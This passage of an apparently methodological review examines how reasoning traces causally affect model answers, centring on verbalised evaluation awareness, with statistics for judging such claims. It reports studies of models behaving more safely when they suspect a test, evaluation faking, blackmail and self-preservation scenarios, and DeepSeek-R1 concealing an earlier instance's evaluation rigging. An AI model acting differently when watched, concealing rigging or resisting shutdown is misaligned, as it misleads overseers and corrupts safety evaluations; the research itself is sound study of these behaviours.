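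They then measured the direct effect for patients with one of the diagnoses. They took traces written without the attribute, stopped each one at 20 points to ask for the answer, and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred diagnosis no longer changed. They added the attribute to the prompt, kept the trace up to that point fixed and recalculated only the answer. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

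Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. This is stronger evidence for nudging than the transplants provide, because the model couldn't have had the answer in advance. The researchers suggest, for example, that normal ranges for laboratory values might differ between men and women, and that the model could apply the right range without saying so. The percentages are less certain than the general result, because they come from only 13 and 14 patients and because an added attribute can do little to change a diagnosis once the model has settled on it.

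The experiment also reveals a route of influence that transplanting text can't separate from the direct effect. When the prompt changes, the model recalculates its internal state at every token of the trace, so the same words can carry different information. When Bürger and colleagues froze only the words, rather than both the words and these internal states, the measured direct effect stayed at about 8% for sex but rose to 22% for the thyroxine query. An ordinary text transplant would count all 22% as direct, although about 8 points of it appear to have passed through the internal states.

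Testing whether an answer needs the trace requires a run without one, and the result depends heavily on how researchers obtain that run. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared requesting a direct answer with forcing one, which they did by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from reasoning when they requested the direct answer and 16.0 when they forced it. A model asked for only an answer may write out some reasoning anyway, which makes the trace look less necessary than it is. Nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. Bürger and colleagues did force the answer, by starting the response with "The final answer is:". Forcing can make the trace look more necessary than it is, if the unfamiliar opening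 makes the model perform worse.

### Scores for bypassing the trace

The direct effect measures how far a prompt's influence bypasses the trace. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) proposed a bypass score, based on a model's internal states, to address the broader question of whether the answer depends on the trace at all. They ran a model with and without a trace, then replaced its internal states at the trace's tokens with those from the run without one. The "trace drop" is the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. The "control drop" is the fall after replacing the states at an equal number of random tokens outside the trace.

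influence = (trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

bypass = 1 − influence

Negative influence values were set to zero. In a pilot with eight prompts and a model with only half a billion parameters, both general-knowledge questions had a bypass score of 100%. The three arithmetic problems scored between 88% and 100%, and the three logic problems scored between 44% and 100%.

The trace can affect the answer even when the bypass score is 100%. If replacing the trace's states made the answer 20 times less likely, and replacing the random tokens did the same, the influence would be zero and the bypass score 100%. Averaging over the model's layers also hides effects. One arithmetic problem had an average influence of 0.08, but the influence reached its maximum of 1 in some groups of layers. The reference answers also had a probability of one in 200,000 or less to begin with,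 so the scores may have little to do with the answers the model would actually give. Because of these limitations, the pilot is useful mainly as a description of a method.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, changed the text instead, contradicting the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and letting the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. The difference between factual and mathematical questions is plausible, but the agent often corrected the contradiction in later steps, so these figures are weak evidence that its answers bypassed its reasoning. The paper also describes a set of 500 queries but discusses results from 30 traces, which are too few to produce all three percentages.

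*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares a model's attention to its real trace with its attention to the same sentences in random order. The difference was 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests the model responds to the content of its reasoning. In a 28-layer model, the leading candidate for the answer stopped changing at layer 7, and the paper concludes that the trace's content arrives too late to affect it. But both results come from observing the model's processing, so they don't show whether a different trace would change the answer.

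### Locating the influence in the model's activations

Mediation analysis can also treat an internal state as the mediator. Researchers call this activation patching, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The experimenter runs a model on an original prompt and an altered one, then repeats the altered run with one internal state restored from the original:

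indirect effect = P(original answer | altered prompt, state restored) − P(original answer | altered prompt)

A large effect means that the state carries much of the difference between the prompts.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied patching to an influence that models often don't mention. They asked two models whether a personal story's author was in the wrong, with or without the user's remark "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The remark lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search followed by manual checking found that at least 4 of Gemma's responses and at least 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged the remark.

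The researchers kept a response fixed and ran the model over it with each prompt, comparing the probabilities of the next token at every position. Because the text was identical, any difference came from the prompt and the internal states. They trained a small network to reproduce the difference by editing those states, and used it to find the most influential positions. These were often in the question itself or at line breaks, indents and punctuation in the response. Finally, they tested these positions by patching in states from the run with the other prompt, and measured

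recovery = 1 − (divergence after patching / divergence before patching)

Patching the question and the filler tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the tests, patching the same number of random tokens recovered between about an eighth and a half as much. These positions carry some of the influence, but more than 80% of the difference remains unexplained. The question's role is not very surprising, since the model processes it straight after the user's remark. The filler tokens are more interesting, because a person reading the trace would see only blank space or punctuation.

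Recovery measures changes in the next token, most of which have little to do with the verdict. Some examples involve small changes in tone, such as whether the author had been treated "unfairly". A state could account for much of the change in wording but very little of the change in answers. To measure how much the states mediate the verdict, an experimenter would have to patch them, let the model write freely and count the final answers.

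Similarity between a model's internal activations can be as misleading as a correlation between words and answers. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features that they treat as concepts. They compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace, then measured how much the probability of the direct answer fell when they removed the shared concepts. Removing shared concepts usually lowered that probability far more than removing random ones. But examples with above-median overlap had an above-median drop only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even a large drop wouldn't show that the answer depended on the trace, because a model could use the same concepts to answer directly and to write a justification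 afterwards.

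## A worked case: does writing "this is a test" change what a model does?

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Traces with such a statement tend to end in safer behaviour. If models behave better because they recognise a test, their scores overstate how safe they will be in ordinary use. Preventing them from writing the statement would correct the scores only if the statement itself causes the safer behaviour. The cause could instead be the idea the statement expresses, an internal state in which the model treats the prompt as a test, or a habit from training. Each of these possibilities, including the words themselves, needs its own experiment.

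### Prompts that look like tests

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) measured the correlation between mentioning a test and refusing in Qwen3-32B, using harmful requests from the FORTRESS safety benchmark. They picked prompts that often led the model to mention a test, then generated 500 traces for each. On 52 of these prompts, the model refused in 63.3% of the traces that mentioned a test and 36.3% of those that didn't.

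The obvious confounder is the prompt, because an extreme request in an odd style may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Weighting each prompt equally shrinks the gap from 27 percentage points to 21. All 52 prompts produced some traces that mention a test and some that don't, so the 21 points are an average of differences within prompts. Differences between prompts therefore can't explain the remaining gap, though the reasoning before the mention still could.

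In another study, the prompt seems to explain more of the behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave three models requests for things like phishing emails and disinformation. QwQ-32B carried out 16.4% of the requests when its trace showed signs of test awareness and 38.8% when it didn't. The researchers think the second group of requests was less harmful.

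Changing the prompt can even make a model mention testing more often but behave less safely. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave a small DeepSeek model the same tasks, framed as either real or hypothetical. The hypothetical versions raised the share of traces with signs of test awareness from 1.7% to 3.9%, but outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%.

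They also added a sentence of context to harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. Compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the sentence said that a grader would assess the response, and from 18.0% to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models may therefore become more cautious after a mention of grading because it suggests that the answer matters, rather than because it suggests a test.

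The system prompt, a model's standing instructions, can also determine whether the model mentions a test at all. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to provoke AI agents to misbehave. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated such mentions even in capable models.

*Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri, 2026) uses a model's scores for possible next tokens as a sign of evaluation awareness. To compare like with like, researchers could use such scores to find points where the model was equally likely to mention a test, then compare the traces in which it did with those in which it didn't.

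### Adding the statement to a trace

An experimenter can test whether the statement is sufficient to change behaviour by writing it into the trace. Schoen and colleagues did this in 2025 to study covert actions, which a model hides from the people it works for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took such actions. These edits test the combined effect of the words and the idea.

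In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began each trace with a fixed statement indicating that the model was being evaluated, then measured the share of safe responses to harmful requests. The share rose by an average of 33 percentage points across 17 models, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B. With three other system prompts, the average increases were 28 to 31 points.

An effect that large is hard to dismiss, but a fixed opening also replaces whatever the model would have written first, which could account for some of the rise. A control opening of the same length, perhaps saying that the request comes from a student, would show how much of the rise depends on the idea of evaluation.

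Fan and colleagues also compared eight versions of the prompt, and models were usually safer with versions that led them to mention evaluation more often. Some versions told the model that it was under evaluation and described the possible consequences, so the prompt could have caused both the mentions and the safer behaviour. A trace that leans towards refusal can also still end in an unsafe answer, as happened in 94.4% of such cases with DeepSeek-R1.

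Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a shorter statement. For each of their 52 prompts, they took a trace that didn't mention a test, replaced a sentence at a random point with "Wait, the user might be testing me," and let the model continue 50 times. It refused in 58.7% of the continuations.

The original traces ended in refusal 42.3% of the time, but this is an imperfect baseline. The researchers chose only traces that never mentioned a test, whereas fresh continuations from the same points would sometimes mention one. The refusal rate across all the model's ordinary traces on these prompts was 46.3%, so the statement seems to add roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Generating continuations from the same points without inserting anything would give a firmer figure, and inserting a placebo such as "Wait, the user might be in a hurry" would show how much of the effect comes from interrupting the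 model.

### Tests of ability and tests of boundaries

Zhuang and Aranguri used a model judge to sort the mentions of a test by whether the model took the user to be testing what it could do (its ability) or what it was willing to do (its boundaries). The table shows how often each kind of trace ended in refusal.

| Test mentioned in the trace | All traces pooled | Each prompt weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
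| None | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| Of ability | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| Of boundaries | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Of both | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| Unspecified | 77.2% | 69.8% |

Mentions of a test of ability and mentions of a test of boundaries both go with more refusal than no mention of a test, although the paper describes the two as having opposite relationships with refusal. They do differ greatly from each other. In a paired comparison within prompts, the model complied in 57.3% of traces that mentioned a test of ability and 25.2% of those that mentioned a test of boundaries, a gap of 32.1 points.

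Labelling may account for part of that gap. A phrase like "testing how I handle such a request" could refer to either kind of test. The person who checked the judge's labels counted it as a boundary test if the surrounding text was about harm or refusal, which ties the label to the outcome. The judge could also use the model's response as evidence, although it was told not to treat a refusal as a sign of a boundary test.

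Inserting the phrases avoids the labelling problem. The next table gives the refusal rate after each of eight of the twelve sentences that Zhuang and Aranguri tried, all beginning "Wait, the user might be testing".

| Rest of the inserted sentence | Refused |
|---|---|
| my ability to follow complex instructions | 48.8% |
| if I follow their instructions | 53.0% |
| my abilities | 55.0% |
| me | 58.7% |
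| my boundaries | 60.4% |
| if I can generate such content | 61.6% |
| if I'll generate harmful content | 68.5% |
| my ability to refuse | 70.7% |

The researchers' main result is the 21.9-point difference between the first and last rows. But "follow complex instructions" and "refuse" also name the two things the model is choosing between, so they might work as suggestions even without a test. Most of the difference also comes from a minority of prompts, and it falls to 4.6 points without the 21 that contributed most.

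"My abilities" and "my boundaries" make a cleaner comparison, because neither phrase hints as directly at what to do. The gap between them is 5.4 points, about a sixth of the 32.1-point correlation. The model's belief about the test's purpose therefore seems to have some effect, but much less than the correlation suggests. One phrase about ability, "if I can generate such content", raised refusal slightly compared with plain "me", contrary to the researchers' prediction. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern and the same exception.

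### Removing the statement

In May 2026 the AI research company Goodfire published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, in which Aranguri and Bloom studied the open model Kimi K2.5. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the study resampled Kimi's output from just before and just after a sentence about being tested, and found that the sentence itself changed how often Kimi complied. This method tests the sentence's effect at the point where the model naturally writes it.

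Zhuang and Aranguri tried the same design with Qwen3-32B on 44 prompts and concluded they couldn't interpret the result. In 66% of the continuations from before the sentence, the model mentioned a test again, and in just over half of those it did so in the next sentence. They considered comparing only the continuations with no later mention, but recognised that these could be different kinds of trace and drew no causal conclusion.

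The published counts allow a simpler comparison that keeps every continuation and so preserves the randomisation. For sentences about a test of ability, the refusal rate was 45.7% when the model continued from before the sentence and 45.5% when it continued from after it. For sentences about a test of boundaries, the rates were 73.5% and 74.6%. The total effects are about −0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, and with only 44 prompts, differences this small could easily be noise.

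These effects are diluted because the model often mentioned a test again after the sentence was removed. If the removal made no difference in those continuations, its effect in the others would be about −0.5 points for ability and 3.6 points for boundaries, still far below the 21-point correlation.

The same counts show that the correlation can mislead even when the prefix is fixed. When the model continued from before a sentence about ability, it refused 54.0% of the time if it mentioned a test again and 32.9% if it didn't. If writing the statement had caused that difference, restoring the original sentence should have brought the refusal rate close to 54%, but it stayed at 45.5%. Something else in those continuations, perhaps growing doubt about the request, probably led to both the later mentions and the refusals.

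### Type hints without the statement

A model can refuse a harmful request for many reasons, so refusal is a poor measure of whether it has recognised a test. Hua and colleagues instead trained models to do something harmless and distinctive when they suspect a test, which is to add type hints to Python code. (Type hints are labels that state what kind of data a piece of code expects.)

A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute studied one of these models, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron. It had been trained on documents stating that evaluators like type hints and ordinary users prefer simpler code. When told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the model used type hints about 70% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt described ordinary use. Nearly all of the additional type hint use occurred in responses where the model mentioned evaluation in writing.

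The statement may be less essential than that pattern suggests. When the researcher resampled the traces that mentioned evaluation until they no longer did, about half still led to type hints, compared with a normal rate of about 10%.

Resampling until no mention remains is a filter on finished text, like the one that can bias the blackmail results. Here it probably makes the statement look more important than it is, because it discards the continuations most concerned with evaluation, which are probably also the most likely to contain type hints. Without that bias, even more of the type hints might have survived.

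The type hints that remain after resampling could come from reasoning that never mentions a test, such as reasoning about professional coding standards, or from a route that bypasses the trace. When told to answer without reasoning, the model used type hints about 25% of the time under evaluation and 11% otherwise. The researcher infers that each route contributes about 15 points. This assumes that the route bypassing the trace is equally strong whether or not the model reasons, which may not be true. The results were also sensitive to the exact wording of the prompts.

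Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled two models of this kind until no detected mention of being tested remained, then compared their use of type hints in evaluation-like and ordinary contexts. The remaining gap was 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. In mediation terms, these gaps are the part of the prompt's influence that doesn't pass through an explicit statement.

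The Qwen3.5 result leaves little doubt that the behaviour can occur without the words. The Nemotron figure is weaker evidence of how much the statement mattered, because that depends on the gap before resampling. Removing the mentions left a gap of 7 points, which would be an 88% reduction if the original gap was 60 points but only a 12.5% reduction if it was 8.

Both experiments separate writing "this is a test" from recognising the test. But training gave these models a simple rule linking tests to type hints, and a model might need to reason more explicitly before deciding whether to refuse or deceive someone.

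### Training against the statement

Donnelly and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test. They then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. They paired the model's traces with edited versions that left out any mention of tests, and used the edited versions as the preferred texts.

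The training reduced mentions of a test without removing the symbol. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the original model identified the prompt as a test question in 34.5% of traces. The trained model did so in 17.0%, yet 99.7% of its answers contained the symbol. So more than 80% of its answers must have signalled a test without any detected mention in the trace.

This experiment tests the claim about training habits, and it shows that training can separate what a model writes about a test from how it responds to one. But the training pairs also rewarded the symbol directly, so its persistence isn't evidence that a behaviour would normally outlast the mentions. A better experiment would leave the behaviour out of the training pairs and check whether it declined along with the mentions. Even then, a decline in the behaviour could mean that the model had become worse at recognising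 tests.

A newer model can also mention tests less often than its predecessor while recognising more of them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison in which the UK institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two versions, spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

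### Steering the internal state

If recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't write that it is being tested, researchers need to change the internal state itself to measure the effect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, first checked how closely that state matches what models write. In six open models, they found a direction in the activations that separated test prompts from ordinary ones reasonably well but barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested, with rank correlations below 0.19.

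Those low correlations are weaker evidence against a link than they appear, because models rarely mentioned tests. If a model mentions a test in a share p of its responses, the highest possible rank correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, with possible mentions in 5.3% of responses, the maximum is 0.39 and the observed correlation was 0.188. But in four of the six models, the best correlation was no higher than those from random directions. Steering models towards the test side of the direction made them mention tests more often, so the state can affect whether a model mentions a test, even though it predicts those mentions poorly.

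Abdelnabi and Salem measured the effect of steering on behaviour. They edited the weights of three models to increase or reduce test awareness, then asked the models to carry out harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, by calling a software tool. The table shows how often each model called the tool when the request named a real university.

| Model | Steered away from test awareness | Not steered | Steered towards test awareness |
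|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Only the Qwen3 result after steering away from test awareness fits the idea that such awareness makes models safer. The other two models carried out more of the harmful tasks when steered towards it. This may be because "test" can mean that someone is judging the model or that nothing in the scenario is real, and a model might treat forging a document as less harmful in an imaginary situation. The steering increased statements expressing both meanings. In QwQ, the share of traces that treated a scenario as hypothetical rose from 32.0% to 71.2% on one set of prompts.

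Steering can also change which kind of test the model mentions, which a single score for test awareness would not show. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards test awareness by a different method, tests of ability rose from 28.9% to 57.0% of the mentions, and tests of boundaries fell from 43.9% to 19.4%.

Steering a model in opposite directions sometimes changes its behaviour in the same direction. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed self-preservation bias 33.2% of the time without steering, 22.4% when steered away from test awareness, and 27.0% when steered towards it. The results varied a lot, and the simplest explanation is that steering disrupted the model in general or that the differences are noise.

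Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made a more targeted change in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same traces. They then fixed each of those neurons at its average activity over the other sentences. Without this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of traces mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. When it was applied to 5,000 neurons, at most 1.4% did.

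QwQ-32B also refused less often, but the loss of the statement explains little of the drop. On a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, holding only 1,000 neurons fixed clearly reduced mentions of a test but left refusals close to their usual level. On another benchmark, there were questions where the model didn't mention a test with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered its refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%. There was no statement to remove, so the neurons must have affected refusal in some other way.

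The same neurons may contribute directly to refusal. When the researchers repeated the intervention but kept the part of the neurons' output associated with refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned. They attribute 48 to 57% of the drop to this direct contribution, 4 to 10% to the missing text, and the remaining 39 to 47% to weaker recognition or other internal changes.

The small share for text is probably an overestimate, since the intervention also weakened recognition in the traces that lost a mention. Selection may also inflate the share, because it comes from runs that had mentioned a test before the intervention. If such runs refuse unusually often, fresh runs on the same questions would refuse less even without any intervention.

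However, the 4 to 10% is a share of the total drop and doesn't measure the effect of a single statement. Suppose 15% of traces mention a test, and removing the mention lowers refusal by 10 points in those traces. The overall rate would fall by only 1.5 points, which is 10% of a 15-point total drop.

### Which disagreements remain

Some of the apparent conflicts between these studies arise because they address different questions. In Qwen3-32B, inserting a statement about a test raised refusal by roughly 12 to 16 points, while removing one changed it by about a point. Insertion adds the idea to traces that lacked it, whereas removal leaves in place the prompt and reasoning that led the model to the idea, so the model can continue in much the same way.

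The 33-point rise that Fan and colleagues report is compatible with the neuron study's 4 to 10% because the two figures measure different effects. Fan and colleagues put a statement into every trace, whereas the neuron study estimates how much the loss of naturally occurring statements contributed to a fall in refusals.

The results on reading recognition from activations also look contradictory. Montoya and colleagues removed every mention and report that probes were still predictive, scoring 0.81 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Donnelly and colleagues tried several methods, including probes, and none reliably predicted when their model would add its symbol. They were trying to tell whether a model recognised a test in a particular run, which is probably harder than distinguishing evaluation contexts from ordinary ones.

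The difference between Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B is harder to explain, because the researchers used the same design for both. Zhuang and Aranguri suggest that in Qwen the prompt and prefix determine whether the model mentions a test. That would explain why Qwen so often mentions a test again when it continues from before the sentence, but in about 31 to 39% of those continuations it didn't. If the statement had an effect of 12 to 16 points in those cases, the overall difference should have been about 4 to 6 points, but it was close to zero. Either the two models use such statements differently, or the statement matters more on some prompts than others. Testing both models on the same prompts and counting every continuation would help distinguish these explanations.

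The results for QwQ-32B conflict even more directly. Abdelnabi and Salem reduced the model's test awareness and it carried out fewer harmful tasks, while Feng, Minegishi and colleagues suppressed neurons associated with mentions of tests and it refused less often. The studies used different requests and changed different parts of the model, and one or both interventions may have affected more than the model's recognition of tests. The random controls in the neuron study make general disruption an unlikely explanation, but about half of the effect came from a direct contribution to refusal, according to the study's own analysis. Researchers could find out whether the disagreement is about test awareness by applying both interventions to the same requests and separating the model's belief that someone is judging it from its belief that the scenario is imaginary.

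## Sample sizes, replication and judging a published claim

Several results on evaluation awareness depend on differences of a few percentage points. How much such a difference means depends on how many runs and prompts it comes from and how many other comparisons the researchers made.

### How many rollouts a difference needs

Suppose an experimenter generates n rollouts with a sentence and n without it, and the outcome occurs at rates p₁ and p₂. The observed difference varies by chance, with a standard error of

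√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 100 rollouts a side and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the rates is 7.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The margin is narrower for rare outcomes, at about 5 points when both rates are near 3%.

To detect a true difference d with 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would give a statistically significant result, the experimenter needs

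n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

When rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,570 rollouts a side, and detecting 20 points takes about 98. The usual 100 rollouts are therefore enough only for large effects. If the true effect is 5 points, 100 rollouts a side will detect it about 11% of the time. An estimate from that sample must be at least 14 points to be significant, nearly three times the true effect, so small studies that report only their significant results will exaggerate the effect.

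Very small samples can miss even large effects. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, calculates that five runs per condition give only a 15% to 23% chance of detecting a large effect.

When researchers report no effect, the useful figure is the smallest effect they could have detected with 80% power. This is 2.8 times the standard error, or 20 percentage points with 100 rollouts in each group.

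### Testing many sentences

If an experimenter tests 100 sentences that have no effect, about five will appear significant at the 5% level. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 have a real effect and the study has 80% power. About 8 of those will appear significant, along with about 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the significant results will be false positives.

Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first failure, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the kth smallest with k × 0.05/100 and is more lenient, because it limits only the expected share of discoveries that are false. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison, including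 those a researcher might prefer not to report. Correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 100 rollouts a side, the first sentence would need a difference of about 25 points to pass Holm's threshold.

Picking out the highest scores creates the same problem, even without a formal test. Aditya and Gerson work on model forensics, which tries to establish why a model did something suspicious. In one of their scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 finds a note in which an earlier instance of itself admits to rigging an evaluation, and must decide whether to report it. They resampled two traces, generating 50 continuations from just before each sentence and 50 from just after, and looked at the three sentences in each trace that most increased concealment. Three of these six sentences were about the earlier instance, with scores of 20.7, 17.5 and 10.0 points. But if a trace has 50 sentences with no effect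 and concealment rates near 50%, the highest score will be about 22 points by chance. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the sentences had an effect, and the researchers note that they resampled only two traces.

Neighbouring sentences also share data when the runs that start after one sentence serve as the replacement runs for the next. If the outcome happens to be unusually common in that shared batch, the first sentence will seem to make it more likely and the next will seem to make it less likely. If the next sentence reverses a jump, the jump is probably noise.

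### Prompts and rollouts

More rollouts from one prompt give a more precise estimate for that prompt, but they say nothing about how the effect varies across prompts. With K prompts,

standard error² = (variance of the true effect between prompts + chance variance within a prompt) / K

Suppose the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten prompts with 100 rollouts per prompt on each side give a standard error of 5.2 points. Increasing this to 1,000 rollouts per prompt on each side only reduces the error to 4.8 points, whereas 100 prompts with 10 rollouts per prompt on each side reduce it to 2.7 points with the same total as the original design. A researcher who treated the original design's rollouts, 1,000 in total on each side, as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points, less than half the true figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024)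 measured this kind of understatement in ordinary model evaluations.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing, planned for 72 pairs of runs per model, two for each of 36 tasks. The final analysis applied the correction by treating the task as the unit, so the planned power no longer applied. The paper instead reports the smallest detectable differences in correctness, which were 3 to 21 points depending on the model.

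Researchers cannot estimate how much results vary between prompts if they test only one. The blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues used four models but a single scenario, so their margins of error apply only to that scenario.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

If a sentence raises the blackmail rate by 20 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other half, its average effect is zero. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the sentence doesn't matter. Reporting the effect for each prompt avoids this problem, but those estimates will differ even if the true effect is the same everywhere. With 100 rollouts per condition, chance alone gives them a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the observed standard deviation is 16 points, the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about √(16² − 7²), or 14 points.

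### Why a divergence is never quite zero

Averaging Kullback–Leibler divergences stops opposite effects from cancelling out, but the chance errors no longer cancel either. For two similar distributions, the divergence is roughly half the sum of (difference in probability)² / probability over the outcome classes. Two samples from the same distribution will always differ a little, and squaring makes every difference count as positive. With k well-filled classes and samples of n and m,

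expected divergence when nothing differs ≈ (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

For six classes and 100 samples per side, this is 0.05, more than twice the 0.020 that a real rise from 50% to 60% in a two-way outcome produces.

The averages of 0.001 to 0.003 that Macar and colleagues report for survival sentences are far below 0.05. This is possible if nearly all the runs end in the same class, since two batches that both end entirely in blackmail have an estimated divergence of exactly zero. The noise floor therefore has to be estimated from the same data as the reported divergence. A researcher can mix the two batches, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, recalculate the divergence, repeat this a thousand times and take the average as the noise floor.

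The floor also differs between kinds of sentence. If only 10 of the 100 replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original, the formula gives a floor above 0.25. In the study by Bogdan and colleagues, calculation sentences had few such replacements, which probably inflated their scores, but they still scored lower than planning sentences.

### Confirming a claim on new data

Researchers often form a claim by reading traces, and those traces can't then provide an independent test of it. The simplest solution is to explore one set of traces and test the claim on another. New rollouts on the same prompts show whether the original result was due to chance, while new prompts and models show how far it extends.

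Preregistration means publishing the claim, the contrast, the sample size and the rules for excluding runs before generating the test data. It is especially useful here because so many choices of keyword, threshold and category are defensible. It also adds little delay, since a new batch of rollouts takes hours rather than the years a medical trial might need.

A demanding way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents the output of common interpretability techniques and asked them to predict how a model's behaviour would change when its prompt changed. None of the techniques improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor. An explanation can therefore seem informative without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

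Another useful check is to run the whole analysis on data where the claim must be false. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), standard methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For reasoning traces, an equivalent check is to compare two batches of continuations from the same point as if a sentence separated them; any effect the analysis finds is an error.

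### A scale of wording

Verbs like "drives" and "leads to" don't tell a reader which experiment supports a claim. The following wordings do.

| Wording | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanies the outcome | Traces with the feature end in the outcome more often | Words like "wait" and wrong answers across different AIME problems |
| Predicts the outcome within the same prompt | The difference remains among traces from the same prompt | Failed steps and wrong answers in ten models |
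| Changes the outcome when inserted | Inserting it has more effect than a placebo edit at the same points | Inserted reasons to leave out Einstein, where the effect was too large to need a placebo |
| Is needed for the outcome | The outcome becomes rarer when the model can't express the feature in any wording | Sentences about the earlier instance in DeepSeek-R1's traces |
| Carries the influence of something else | A trace written under one prompt shifts the outcome under another, or the prompt's influence shrinks when the trace stays fixed | The patient's sex in thyroid diagnoses |

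In the fourth example, Aditya and Gerson rejected each sentence DeepSeek-R1 wrote that relied on the identity of the note's author, and made the model write another. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences were needed for some of the concealment but not most of it.

A claim can meet one requirement in the table without meeting those above or below it. For example, the evidence justifies saying that Qwen3-32B's statements about being tested change the outcome when inserted, but not that they are needed.

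All five wordings describe averages over many runs. "The model blackmailed him because it wrote that sentence" is a stronger claim about a single run. If blackmail occurs in 60% of runs with the sentence and 50% of runs without it, at least a sixth of the blackmail runs with the sentence would not have involved blackmail without it, but nobody can tell which ones.

### A checklist for readers and reviewers

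1. Does the paper define the feature, the outcome and the contrast precisely enough for someone else to repeat the study?
2. How well do the labels agree with careful human labels, and could the labeller of the feature see the outcome?
3. Do the runs being compared share a prompt and, for a causal claim about a sentence, a prefix?
4. If the researchers edited a trace, did they also run a placebo edit and an unedited version, and would the model plausibly have written the new text?
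5. Did they select or discard runs because of how the runs ended or what the model wrote later?
6. How many prompts, traces and rollouts are there, and do the standard errors allow for rollouts that share a prompt?
7. If they found no effect, what is the smallest effect they could have detected?
8. How many comparisons did they make, including unreported ones, and did they correct for the number?
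9. If they report a divergence, what is its noise floor?
10. Does the effect have the same direction on most prompts?
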